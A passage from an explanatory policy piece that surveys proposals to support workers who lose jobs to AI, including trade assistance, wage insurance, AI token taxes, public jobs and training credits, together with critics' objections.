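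Other proposals aim to make it easier to show what caused a job loss. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, would extend trade assistance to technology and have the Labor Department keep a list of affected occupations. Using a list is quicker than investigating, but it has the same flaw as the Goldman Sachs study's method, which classified people by occupation rather than by why they lost their jobs. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would revive the trade programme and let a single worker apply on behalf of a group. Four senators from both parties want better records first, and their AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve the tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and study a rapid retraining programme.

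Leibenluft would make most help available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, and add extra support for particular shocks. He argues that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid person who lost a job to AI more generously than a low-paid person laid off for another reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours helping people who lose a job for any reason. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, combines a national floor for unemployment benefits with federal wage insurance. Robert Litan, who has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, published a costed plan for "transition insurance" in October (Litan 2026, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*).

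Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run jobless benefits and retraining, which would also bring them into contact with new members. Unions already help run such services through Sweden's councils. But the councils rely on collective agreements, which cover most Swedish workers but few American ones.

People also disagree about how to fund this support. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that mass displacement would leave fewer people paying into social insurance just as more needed it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax on large AI companies, proposed by three House Democrats in August, that would avoid this problem. It would take 2 percent of the value of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raised more. The rates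 would rise with unemployment. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. Anthropic's Amodei has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models.

The House bill would spend the money on creating jobs in construction, child care and elder care. This would directly address a shortage of vacancies, which training and wage insurance can't do. Edwards similarly suggests letting people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits. But Card, Kluve and Weber found that public job schemes did less than other programmes to help people into later work. Still, if ordinary employers have stopped hiring, a public job may be worth having even if it doesn't lead to another.

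A bill from two congressmen, one from each party, aims to help workers before they lose their jobs. It would refund employers 30 percent of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Some firms would claim the money for courses they were going to run anyway. Evidence from Germany gives the idea some support, since car workers who moved to new tasks at the same plant did far better than those who had to leave.

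Solon and Gramm (2026) oppose most of these programmes. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they argue that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Phil Gramm is a former Republican senator. Their case is strongest against long benefits tied to weak training, which kept many participants in the trade programme out of work for years. Wage insurance pays only people who have taken a job, and it brought workers back to work about three months sooner, so their case against it is weakest.
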